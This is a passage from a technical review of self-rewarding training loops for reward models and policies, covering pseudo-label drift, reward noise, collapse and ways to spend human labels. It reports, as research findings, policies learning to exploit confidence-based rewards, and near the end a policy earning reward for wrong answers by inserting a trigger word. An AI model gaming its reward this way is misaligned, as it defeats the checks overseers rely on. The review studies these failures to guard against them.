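| M1 | 80.24 | 80.24 | 78.39 | 78.39 |
| M2 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 78.01 | 81.04 |
| M3 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 77.48 | 81.73 |
| M4 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 75.83 | 82.26 |
| M5 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 64.22 | 81.73 |
| M6 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 59.29 | 82.49 |

Between M2 and M3, the plain loop scored lower on four of the five tests, while CREAM improved on all five. Stopping at M3 would have shown only a small decline in the plain loop's average, which fell another 12 points over the next three rounds.

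CREAM helped Llama-2, a weaker model, much less. In two rounds, Llama-2's score fell from 49.4 to 40.1 with the plain loop and rose to 50.5 with CREAM. A loop with an outside reward model, which also used the correct answers from the training data, reached 59.4. With Llama-3, CREAM ended slightly ahead of the outside reward model after two rounds, at 83.4 against 82.1.

It is not entirely clear why CREAM works. Wang, He and colleagues want the model to learn less from responses of similar quality, on which successive models often disagree. But because the published algorithm averages C over all prompts, a doubtful pair gets the same soft label as a clear one. The average in the first round was only 0.39, so the soft label trained the model to slightly prefer the response it had ranked last. They consider 0.39 acceptable because training at that value doesn't rely heavily on reversed preferences.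 Accuracy still rose in that round, which suggests that the gain had little to do with the quality of the ranking.

The low value may arise partly because the first round compares two rankings based on different measures. The previous model in that round is the initial model itself, whose implicit reward is zero for every response, so the algorithm uses its plain likelihoods to rank the current model's responses instead. In the second round, C reached 0.92, which is close to a hard label. A version with a hand-picked constant in place of the measured value scored 81.3 after two rounds, two points below CREAM. Changing the value between rounds may explain that difference, but it may also be due to chance, since each method has only one reported score.

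Wang, He and colleagues also prove that the plain loop converges. Neither choosing the labels that the current model favours nor fitting the next model to them can raise the training loss, so it never increases. But the loss measures how well the model fits its own labels, not how accurate they are. The proof also compares losses across rounds as if the responses stayed the same, although each round samples new ones from a different model. A loss that has fallen on the old responses may be higher on the new ones.

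### What agreement can detect

Comparing judgments, as *GRAM-R²* does with majority votes, can expose errors that change from one model or attempt to the next, but not errors that stay the same. The results for CREAM suggest that models repeat many of their errors. Successive models agreed on up to 92% of pairs, yet ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70% in separate tests. If two models with 70% accuracy agreed on 92% of the same pairs, they would disagree on 8%, with exactly one of them wrong each time. Both would then be wrong on (30 + 30 − 8) / 2 = 26% of all pairs, so checking for disagreement would miss most of their errors.

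*ConsistRM* adds the average of eight current votes to the average of earlier pseudo-labels, which can delay the correction of a repeated mistake. Suppose all earlier labels wrongly favour the first response, so their average is +1. Even if all eight current votes favour the second response, their average is −1 and the sum is zero. The method treats this as a tie and rewards neither verdict. The label can't reverse until a later pass, and the model in these experiments made only four passes through the data.

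Compared with ordinary majority voting, the memory modestly raised the average score over five benchmarks, from 69.5 to 70.3 for Qwen3-4B and from 71.7 to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B. The full method, which also rewards similar critiques, scored 2.4 points above the untrained 4B model and 2.6 points above the untrained 8B model.

One of the five benchmarks, PPE Preference, records people's choices between chatbot responses. Majority voting lowered Qwen3-4B's score on it from 63.3 to 61.8 while raising its RewardBench score from 78.6 to 81.6. An overall average can hide this kind of movement away from human preferences. *ConsistRM* raised Qwen3-4B's PPE score to 65.1 and Qwen3-8B's from 63.8 to 67.7. These results are encouraging for a judge trained without human labels, but the model judged a fixed set of pairs and didn't write any of the responses, so its mistakes couldn't change which responses it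 judged.

### How rewards can be right when labels are wrong

The most detailed measurements of drift come from mathematics, because researchers can check the model's rewards against known answers. In a common version of the loop, the model answers each problem several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that give this answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

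Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define the reward noise rate for a problem with G responses as

ρ_noise = (1/G) Σ |r_i − r*_i|,

where r_i is the reward that training uses and r*_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. When the majority answer is correct, every reward is correct and the noise is zero. When the majority answer is wrong, the noise is p_m + p_t, where p_m is the share of responses with the majority answer and p_t is the share with the true answer.

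Suppose a policy answers a problem 16 times. Three responses give the same wrong answer, two give the correct answer, and the other eleven each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, so the three responses that match it are wrongly rewarded and the two correct responses wrongly receive 0. The other eleven correctly receive 0, so 69% of the rewards are correct even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

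This explains a result from *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a study of training on majority votes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 37% of the majority labels in that study were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If all the rewards were right on the problems with correct labels, about 87% were right on the problems with wrong labels. On the problems with wrong labels, the leading wrong answer and the true answer therefore made up only about 13% of responses on average.

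Training can go in the wrong direction even when a high share of the rewards are correct. In the example with 16 responses, the three that receive a reward are all wrong. Training makes them more likely and the other thirteen, including the two correct ones, less likely.

If the policy later gives the same wrong answer 12 times and the correct answer once, 13 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The pseudo-label hasn't changed, but reward accuracy has fallen from 69% to 19%, while the average reward the policy gives itself has risen from 0.19 to 0.75.

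### Drift and collapse

Actual training runs show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe results from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which studied several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 80% to 48% in about 260 training steps, even as the reward the model gave itself rose. Every such reward it studied eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of problems. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. The study attributes this to sharpening, in which training increases the probability of whatever the model already favours.

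Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable, yet accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. A policy can gain accuracy by answering some problems more reliably while it stops solving others that it used to solve only rarely.

Tan and colleagues measured how strongly the rewards depend on the policy with a second quantity, the self-feedback bias rate:

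ρ_selfbias = 1 − (1/G) Σ |r_i − r̃_i|.

Here r̃_i is the reward that the policy would give the response using only its own samples. If training uses exactly these rewards, as in an ordinary majority vote, the rate is 1. A high rate isn't an error in itself, since the policy may be right, but it means that incorrect majorities reinforce themselves as well as correct ones.

To separate the effects of these quantities, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on artificial arithmetic problems and altered the true rewards in controlled ways. As noise increased, it first slowed learning, then lowered final accuracy, and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Stronger dependence on the policy helped when the majority was correct and hurt when it was wrong.

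In ordinary self-rewarding runs on the same problems, noise accumulated and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. Majority voting is prone to this because it makes mistakes only when the most common answer is wrong. More responses are then wrongly rewarded than wrongly denied a reward, because the chosen answer is more common than the correct one.

### Frozen and updated judges

Freezing the judge would stop its mistakes from growing with the policy's, but it would keep the mistakes it already has, and the policy can learn to exploit them. The policy's responses also move away from those the judge scores reliably. Kim and colleagues gave this as the reason PairRM fell behind SPA.

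Gupta and Joshi report a direct comparison from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2026), which used self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in the text of a response, as the reward. The policy had learned to exploit this score by about step 100 when a frozen copy of the model computed it, but training remained stable for 150 steps when the current model did.

Updating the judge along with the policy can prevent some exploitation, because a trick that earns a high score from the initial model may stop working after an update. But the update can also train the judge to reward the trick, and 150 steps is a short test. In longer runs by other teams, self-certainty collapsed even with an updated model.

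### Combining two policies

Tan and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER) to weaken the link between a policy and its rewards. Two policies each answer every problem eight times, and their pooled answers determine the pseudo-label. Suppose the first policy gives a wrong answer six times and the correct one twice, while the second gives the same wrong answer once and the correct one seven times. With the first policy's answers alone, the wrong answer would be rewarded, but in the pool the correct answer wins nine to seven.

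The reward combines a hard vote with a soft one:

r_i = (1 − α) × pooled share of the response's answer + α × majority vote.

The weight α is close to 1 when the two policies are confident in the same answer. If they are uncertain, a correct minority answer still receives some credit. RLER also trains on fewer responses with the majority answer when confidence is low. Each policy trains on a different part of the data, which helps keep their mistakes different. At the end, RLER merges the policies' weights into one model.

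The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The policy as a prompted judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of responses with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
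| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER scored 2.2 points higher than the best earlier method and 1.4 points lower than training on true answers. Its accuracy improved smoothly as the training set grew from 8,000 to over a million samples. But pooling does not protect against mistakes that both policies make, and both started from the same model.

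All the self-rewarding methods, including RLER, reduced the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct, whereas training on true answers slightly increased it. Except for the prompted judge, the self-rewarding methods made the policy more accurate on average, but they all left it with fewer correct answers on hard problems.

The prompted judge is the closest of these methods to judging open-ended responses, and it nearly halved the policy's accuracy. The drop may reflect the judging ability of a small mathematics model more than self-judging in general. The benchmark results also call for some caution, because Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw problems from MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, in its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems.

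### Averaging over possible groups

A majority vote also depends on which responses happen to be in the group. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this element of chance with a method called GMAE, which samples 32 responses per problem and trains on 16 of them. For each of those 16, GMAE considers up to 10,000 possible groups containing that response and 15 of the other 31. It records how often the response would be rewarded, then averages the resulting training signals.

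Suppose 14 of the 32 responses give the correct answer and 18 give the same wrong answer. Among the possible groups that include a particular correct response, the correct answer wins outright in 19% and ties in another 25%. Using a single group could therefore reward or penalise the response by luck, whereas GMAE always gives it partial credit.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, majority voting averaged 37.1% on eight benchmarks with GMAE, compared with 34.5% without it. The best version of GMAE reached 38.0%, compared with 35.2% for the strongest other self-rewarding method and 40.9% for training on true answers. Across four base models, the best version led the other self-rewarding methods by 2.0 to 2.8 points. Every self-rewarding method generated 32 responses per problem, so extra samples don't explain the lead. Training used only mathematics, but scores on science, general knowledge and programming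 also rose.

Accuracy with GMAE rose steadily throughout training, while several other methods improved at first and then collapsed. Near the end of training, GMAE also left fewer problems with no correct responses than ordinary majority voting did. This is good evidence that a self-rewarding run needn't collapse quickly.

But training lasted only 211 steps, whereas even the most stable settings in the earlier study had collapsed by roughly step 1,000. Wang, Liu and colleagues also checked accuracy on 500 validation problems every 20 steps and used the best version of each model for the final tests. A developer without true answers couldn't choose the stopping point this way.

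Averaging over groups removes random error but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. In the example, the wrong answer still wins in more groups than the correct one, so training favours it on average. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that stabilising training without any outside signal delays collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong majority.

### From mathematics to human preferences

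Most of these runs use problems with checkable answers, so extending their results to human preferences is an inference. Some of the mechanism plausibly carries over, since a model that overrates flattery would reward itself for writing more of it. But the speed of drift in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast a model would drift toward flattery.

Majority voting also works differently. Two essays or pieces of advice are rarely identical, so there may be no majority response to reward. A model can instead vote on which of two responses is better, but this loses an advantage of mathematics, where wrong answers are scattered and many correctly go unrewarded even when the majority answer is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, when the majority is wrong, every other vote is for the true verdict, so p_m + p_t = 1 and every reward is wrong. If 37% of the majority labels were correct, only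 37% of the rewards would be, not 92%.

Research on medical answers comes closer to human preferences, although it uses a separate judge instead of a self-rewarding policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge credited answers for each criterion they met on a list. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, when other models compared the answers without the list, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out some of what made an answer good.

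## Experiments that keep human labels inside the loop

Most of the methods so far use their human labels before self-training begins. Developers can also hold some labels back and use them during the loop to correct bias in the pseudo-labels, replace the most damaging ones, or detect when more rounds have stopped helping. These uses share one labeling budget, and pairs chosen for one purpose may be useless for another.

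### Correcting the bias of pseudo-labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response in a pool of response pairs. A model's pseudo-labels favour it in 80% of 10,000 pairs. People and the model then both label 500 other pairs, drawn at random from the same source. People favour the longer response in 65% of these pairs and the model favours it in 80%. They disagree on 20%.

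Simply pooling all the labels gives 79.3%, because the pseudo-labels outnumber the human ones by twenty to one. A debiased estimate uses the human labels to measure the model's error instead. Let f be 1 if the pseudo-label favours the longer response and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the human label. Then

estimate = average of f over the 10,000 pairs + average of (h − f) over the 500 pairs.

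If both sets come from the same source, the expected value is E[f] + E[h] − E[f] = E[h], however bad the pseudo-labels are. In this example, the expected value is 80% + (65% − 80%) = 65%.

The pseudo-labels can still make the estimate more precise. The difference h − f is 1 or −1 when the labels disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average square is 0.20 and its variance is 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1775. The standard error is therefore

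√(0.1775/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.0193.

The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/500) = 0.0213. Lowering it to 0.0193 with only human labels would take about 613 of them, so the 10,000 pseudo-labels reduce the error as much as about 113 more human labels would.

That gain is modest, and a larger pool would hardly improve it. Even with infinitely many pseudo-labels, the standard error would be 0.0188, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 human-labeled pairs. The correction can also make the estimate less precise. If the pseudo-labels disagreed with the human labels on 30% of pairs instead of 20%, the standard error would be 0.0239, equivalent to losing 100 of the 500 human labels.

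Giving the pseudo-labels less weight avoids this. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the difference between the two pseudo-label averages. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the pseudo-labels, and λ = 1 gives the estimate above. In the example, the best λ is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 0.0180 and makes the pseudo-labels as useful as about 200 human labels.

### DeDPO and synthetic labels for images

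*DeDPO*, from February 2026, applies this correction to a training loss. It concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Its loss is

average of L(f) over all pairs + average of [L(h) − L(f)] over the human-labelled pairs,

where L(f) and L(h) are the DPO losses on a pair with the pseudo-label and the human label.

This loss is linear in the label, so the correction amounts to giving each human-labelled pair a new target,

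w = f + (number of all pairs / number of human-labelled pairs) × (h − f).

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the factor is 4. When the pseudo-label and the human label agree, the target doesn't change. When the pseudo-label is 1 and the human label is 0, the target is 1 − 4 = −3, so the slope of the loss is σ(m) + 3. The oversized correction makes up for similar mistakes on pairs that nobody has checked.

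With a target of −3, however, the loss falls without limit as the margin on that pair becomes more negative, whereas the ordinary loss cannot fall below zero. A model that can memorise single pairs might therefore keep lowering the loss by making that margin more negative. The convergence theorem in *DeDPO* rules out this risk by assuming that margins stay within fixed bounds. The experiments used short training runs of 1,000 steps for the smaller image model and 100 for the larger.

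The synthetic labels come either from the image model's own implicit reward, which is self-training, or from a pretrained model that can compare images with text. *DeDPO* tried CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL as the pretrained model. In the main experiment, 1,250 pairs had human labels and 3,750 had synthetic ones. The table gives PickScore, a rating from a separate model that others trained on people's choices between images.

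| Labels | SD1.5, plain DPO | SD1.5, corrected | SDXL, plain DPO | SDXL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | – | 22.57 | – |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from the model itself | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from Qwen | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | – | 22.84 | – |

With Qwen's labels and the correction, both image models did about as well as with four times as many human labels. On a second dataset the differences were much smaller, and plain DPO with Qwen's labels slightly outscored the corrected version for SD1.5 (21.69 vs. 21.66).

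CLIP's labels matched human preferences on only about half the pairs, so they were close to random. The correction should then do no better than the human labels alone, and for SDXL both scored 22.57. For SD1.5, however, the corrected version scored 21.90, against 21.76 for the human labels alone. CLIP's labels can hardly explain that gain, which may come from the larger training set or from the way the new targets change the size of the updates.

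*DeDPO* also compared Qwen's labels, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, with correct labels that had a random 20% flipped. Plain DPO scored 21.71 with Qwen's labels and 21.49 with the random flips. This is surprising because Qwen's mistakes showed patterns, and systematic errors ought to do more harm than random ones. For example, Qwen favored images that followed a request for a painting style, while people often preferred the more photographic image. Perhaps Qwen's mistakes fell mostly on pairs where people barely had a preference, whereas random flips also reverse the clear cases.

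None of these tests used human judges. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the corrected SDXL model beat the one trained on all the human labels in about 57% of comparisons for general preference and visual appeal, and lost in 27% to 31%. Repeating the tests with 15 random seeds changed PickScore by only about 0.01, so randomness in image generation is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

### What the correction needs from the labelled sample

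The correction works only if the labeller has not trained on the human-labelled pairs. If the labeller in the length example had memorised the 500 human labels, it would favour the longer response in 65% of those pairs, just as people do, so the measured error would be zero. The estimate would stay at 80%, even though the labeller would still make the same mistakes on the rest of the pool.

Self-training creates this problem, as *DeDPO* acknowledges. In the table, the correction raised PickScore by 0.02 to 0.05 with the model's own labels, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 with Qwen's. PerSPL has a related weakness because it fits its calibration curves to pairs that the model has already trained on.

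A developer could train the labeller on half of the human labels and compute the correction on the other half. *DeDPO* warns that this hurts both models when labels are scarce. The halves can also swap roles, so that every human label is used in the correction and each labeller is tested only on pairs it wasn't trained on. This wastes fewer labels but requires training two labellers in each round.

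The convergence theorem in *DeDPO* bounds the squared error of the trained model by a term of order one over the total number of pairs, plus a term of order the fourth power of the labeller's error. This suggests that a large pool can make up for a mediocre labeller, but the total is a good guide to the error only if the share of human labels stays fixed. In the length example, the standard error barely depended on the number of pseudo-labels. Likewise, in the experiments with about 1,200 human labels, the corrected SD1.5 model scored between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of synthetic labels rose from about 3,800 to 98,800. Plain DPO peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69, so the correction prevented harm from the extra labels but gained little further benefit from them.

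The labelled pairs must also be a random sample, or the developer must know each pair's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Suppose people label the 500 pairs on which the model is least certain, and favour the longer response in 45% of them while the pseudo-labels favour it in 70%. Subtracting that 25-point difference from the whole pool's 80% gives 55%, which is ten points too low. Even a random sample can contain few examples of an important mistake if the mistake is rare. One that affects 2% of pairs will appear in only about ten of 500.

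### Labels for the problems that mislead most

Choosing which examples to label deliberately makes sense when the aim is better training rather than an unbiased average. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on about 17,400 mathematics problems and obtained true answers for 20% of them. The rest received pseudo-labels by majority vote over eight responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the true labels prevented collapse when the problems were targeted but not when they were chosen at random.

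Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change training. For each problem, they compute every response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. They do this once with the true answer and once with the pseudo-label. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two lists of eight numbers:

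gap = √Σ(A_i − Ã_i)².

If the majority is right, the gap is 0 and the true answer adds nothing. If five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the other three are also wrong, the gap is 2.8. Using the true answer stops the policy from learning the mistake, but there is no correct response to reinforce. If the other three are right, the gap is 5.7, the largest possible for eight responses. The pseudo-label then pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, and using the true answer reverses that push.

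Developers cannot use the gap to decide which answers to buy, because computing it requires the true answer. Wang and colleagues include the gap as an "oracle" for comparison. Their practical method, CARE, predicts it in two steps, using the policy's internal states, the lengths of its responses and the distribution of its answers.

1. A small classifier estimates the chance that each majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable 10% or 25% of pseudo-labels, depending on the model.
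2. For the other problems, another classifier predicts how many of the minority responses are right, which determines the gap. CARE buys true answers where the expected gap is largest, up to 20% of all problems, and drops the rest from training.

The purchased answers also train the classifiers for later rounds. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
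|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| 20% true answers, random | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
| 20% true answers, most varied responses | 22.53% | 31.54% | 36.88% |
| 20% true answers, largest true gap | 22.76% | 34.95% | 39.51% |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| All true answers | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

Human labels on randomly chosen problems barely helped, and two of the three models did slightly worse with them than with none. CARE came within a point of full supervision for the 8B model. But CARE also discards more than half of the problems, so its lead over random selection doesn't measure the effect of targeting alone. Comparing the oracle with random selection does isolate that effect, because both keep all the other pseudo-labels. The oracle gained 2.8 points over random selection for the 4B model and 4.1 for the 8B model,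 but nothing for the smallest.

Part of the oracle's advantage is that it never uses a label on a problem whose pseudo-label is already correct. To remove that advantage, Wang and colleagues ran a comparison in which every method requested answers only for problems where the majority answer was wrong. The other methods still collapsed, while the oracle largely avoided collapse. This comparison is better evidence that some wrong labels matter more than others.

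The random, uncertainty-based and oracle methods all did better when they trained only on the 20% of the data with purchased labels and left out the pseudo-labels. In CARE, however, removing the reliable pseudo-labels lowered accuracy.

CARE requests answers only for problems on which it already rates the majority answer as unreliable, so its first classifier receives no labels where it is confident. A confident mistake could therefore stay in the training data for many rounds. Spending a small part of the budget on randomly chosen problems would expose such mistakes and also provide a sample for the debiased estimate.

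### Choosing preference pairs

These results don't carry over directly to preference pairs, because a pair has only two possible labels. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − y, so correcting a wrong pseudo-label changes the slope by 1, whatever the margin. By this measure, every wrong label on a pair is equally worth correcting. Labels can still differ in how likely they are to be wrong, whether they would have entered the training data, and how many other pairs share the mistake.

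A confidence threshold already keeps the pairs on which the model is least confident out of training, yet these are the pairs people are usually asked about to find wrong labels. In the earlier length example, the threshold discards 6,000 pseudo-labels, 41% of them wrong, and keeps 4,000, of which 13.5% are wrong. Having people label 500 randomly chosen discarded pairs would find about 205 mistakes, none of which would have been used in training. Labeling 500 randomly chosen kept pairs instead would find about 68 mistakes that would have gone into the next model's training data, two-thirds of them from the group where the shorter response is better.

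Human labels on the discarded pairs add correct examples that the threshold would have excluded. But some of those pairs are uncertain because people disagree about them, and when opinion is evenly split, one more label gives the model almost no information.

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, found that standard uncertainty-based selection did no better than random choice in reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They attribute this to relying on the model's own uncertainty and propose measuring how well that uncertainty matches a more objective measure. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' table, choosing the problems with the most varied responses beat random choice for only one of three models.

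*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* studies a setting closer to reward modelling, in which a developer obtains reward labels for part of a fixed dataset and also uses them to train a reward model. However, each label is a reward for a single sample rather than a comparison between two. To settle how random and targeted selection compare for preference pairs, researchers would have to collect human labels for the same number of pairs under each method, train otherwise identical reward models, and test both on randomly chosen pairs. Testing on targeted pairs would favour whichever method had selected similar pairs for training.

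### Skywork-Reward-V2 and tens of millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to guide the labelling of a much larger collection. It started from 40 million public preference pairs with labels of uneven quality and ended with 26 million that passed its checks. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

In each round, annotators verified a set of "gold" pairs. They could use search engines and language models and had to check facts and code, but they made the final judgment themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set.

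1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold pairs.
2. Look for gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar unverified pairs. If the model gives the human choice a probability p of at most 0.5, retrieve up to eight. Otherwise retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9.
3. Have several strong language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Combine repeated verdicts from each model, then combine the models.

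A single human label therefore shows where the reward model is weak, directs new labels to that area, and gives the labelling models an example of how a person decided a similar case.

The second stage had no human annotators. If the best reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. Otherwise, the language models decided. Another check, using a reward model trained only on the gold pairs, kept a pair if that model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with the existing label. About five million pairs passed this check without further labelling.

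Keeping pairs because the current reward model agrees with them is close to self-training, and it also fails to filter out shared biases. In the rest of the pipeline, the strong language models add judgments that the reward model didn't have, so much of the training is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from larger ones. *DeDPO* with Qwen's labels, which stay fixed throughout training, is also largely distillation. Gains from such labels are weak evidence of how far a model can improve on its own, and a project without a competent outside model would be unlikely to reproduce them.

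### What human curation added

In experiments on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding checked pairs improved on the starting reward model, but adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not. A model trained on only 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. Adding back the pairs that had failed the checks, with their labels reversed, helped further.

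In single-round tests, letting the language models check the pairs on their own raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Showing them similar human-labelled examples raised it by a further 0.9. Human checking gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the starting model.

Those 2.3 points reflect the help annotators had as well as their own judgment. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With a description of the task and what a good answer would need, they raised it to 72.1, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models, to 74.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is too large to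 explain that way. It supports spending more time on each label, although the "human" curation included a good deal of machine help.

The final 8B reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On PPE Preference, it scored 77.3 against 64.2. The gap was largest on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, at 86.5 against 54.0. This suggests that the checks removed a good deal of bias towards style. Adding the reversed pairs raised the overall average to 88.6.

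The base model also mattered. With the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, which was 6.5 points below the one built on Llama-3.1-8B. The tests of individual steps covered only the first of eight rounds because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. They are good evidence that careful labels helped at the start, but weaker evidence of how much each step contributed to the final score.

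### Deciding when to stop

A held-out set of human comparisons can detect drift, but how small a decline it reveals depends on its size. For a reward model with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/n),

or 2.8 percentage points with 200 pairs and 0.9 with 2,000. A 95% interval is roughly 74% to 86% in the first case and 78% to 82% in the second.

Even 200 labeled pairs can identify a judge that is far too weak. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. That 11-point gap is about four standard errors with 200 labels. However, the study concerned answers that are either right or wrong. When people disagree about a pair, no reward model can match every label, so a fixed target such as 92% may be out of reach, and the change in accuracy between rounds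 is more informative.

Testing successive models on the same pairs makes changes easier to detect, because the pairs that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose a new model corrects the old one on 4% of pairs and makes new mistakes on 6%, so accuracy falls by two points. The standard error of the difference is √((0.10 − 0.02²)/n), which is 2.2 points with 200 pairs and 0.7 with 2,000. Detecting the decline would probably take more than 200 pairs, but 2,000 would probably be enough.

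A decline in a small group is much harder to see. Suppose the reward model's accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on a group that makes up 5% of all pairs, and rises from 80% to 82% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 79.5% to 80.4%, so a larger test set would only strengthen the evidence of improvement unless the group is examined separately. A random test set of 200 pairs contains about ten from the group, and the number judged correctly would fall from about seven to five. A set of 2,000 contains about 100, enough to reveal the drop when that group is scored on its own.

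Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend breaking results down by category. They cite one study of audio in which about two-thirds of the overall gain came from a single template. But checking many groups creates false alarms. If a developer checks 40 groups and none has really changed, about one will still appear to have fallen by at least two standard errors. A developer who already suspects a problem in one group needs fewer labels if they collect them from that group directly. Two hundred pairs from the group give a standard error of about 3.2 points at 70% accuracy, whereas a random sample would need 4,000 pairs to include 200 from that group.

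The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer compares several rounds on the same 200 pairs and keeps the best, the winner's score is partly luck. Choosing among five equally good models with independent errors would overstate accuracy by about 3.3 points on average, though the effect would be smaller for real models because they share many of their errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses its gold pairs both to select models and to find new training data, so accuracy on those pairs is a poor final measure. It kept a separate human-labelled set as a check.

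In a self-rewarding loop, the responses change too, so a human-labeled set collected before the first round gradually stops resembling what the model has to judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Fresh sets of 2,000 pairs in each of five rounds would take 10,000 human labels, nearly as many as the 11,500 pairs that trained the seed model in self-evolved reward learning. Sets of 200 would take 1,000 labels but would reveal only large declines.

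Finding a decline early matters because good labels may not undo it. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could earn rewards for wrong answers by including a trigger, such as a certain word. With a trusted checker in every tenth step, progress was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing collapse required the checker in every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. A developer who finds this kind of behavior may do better to return to a version of the model from before the behavior appeared than to try to train it away.
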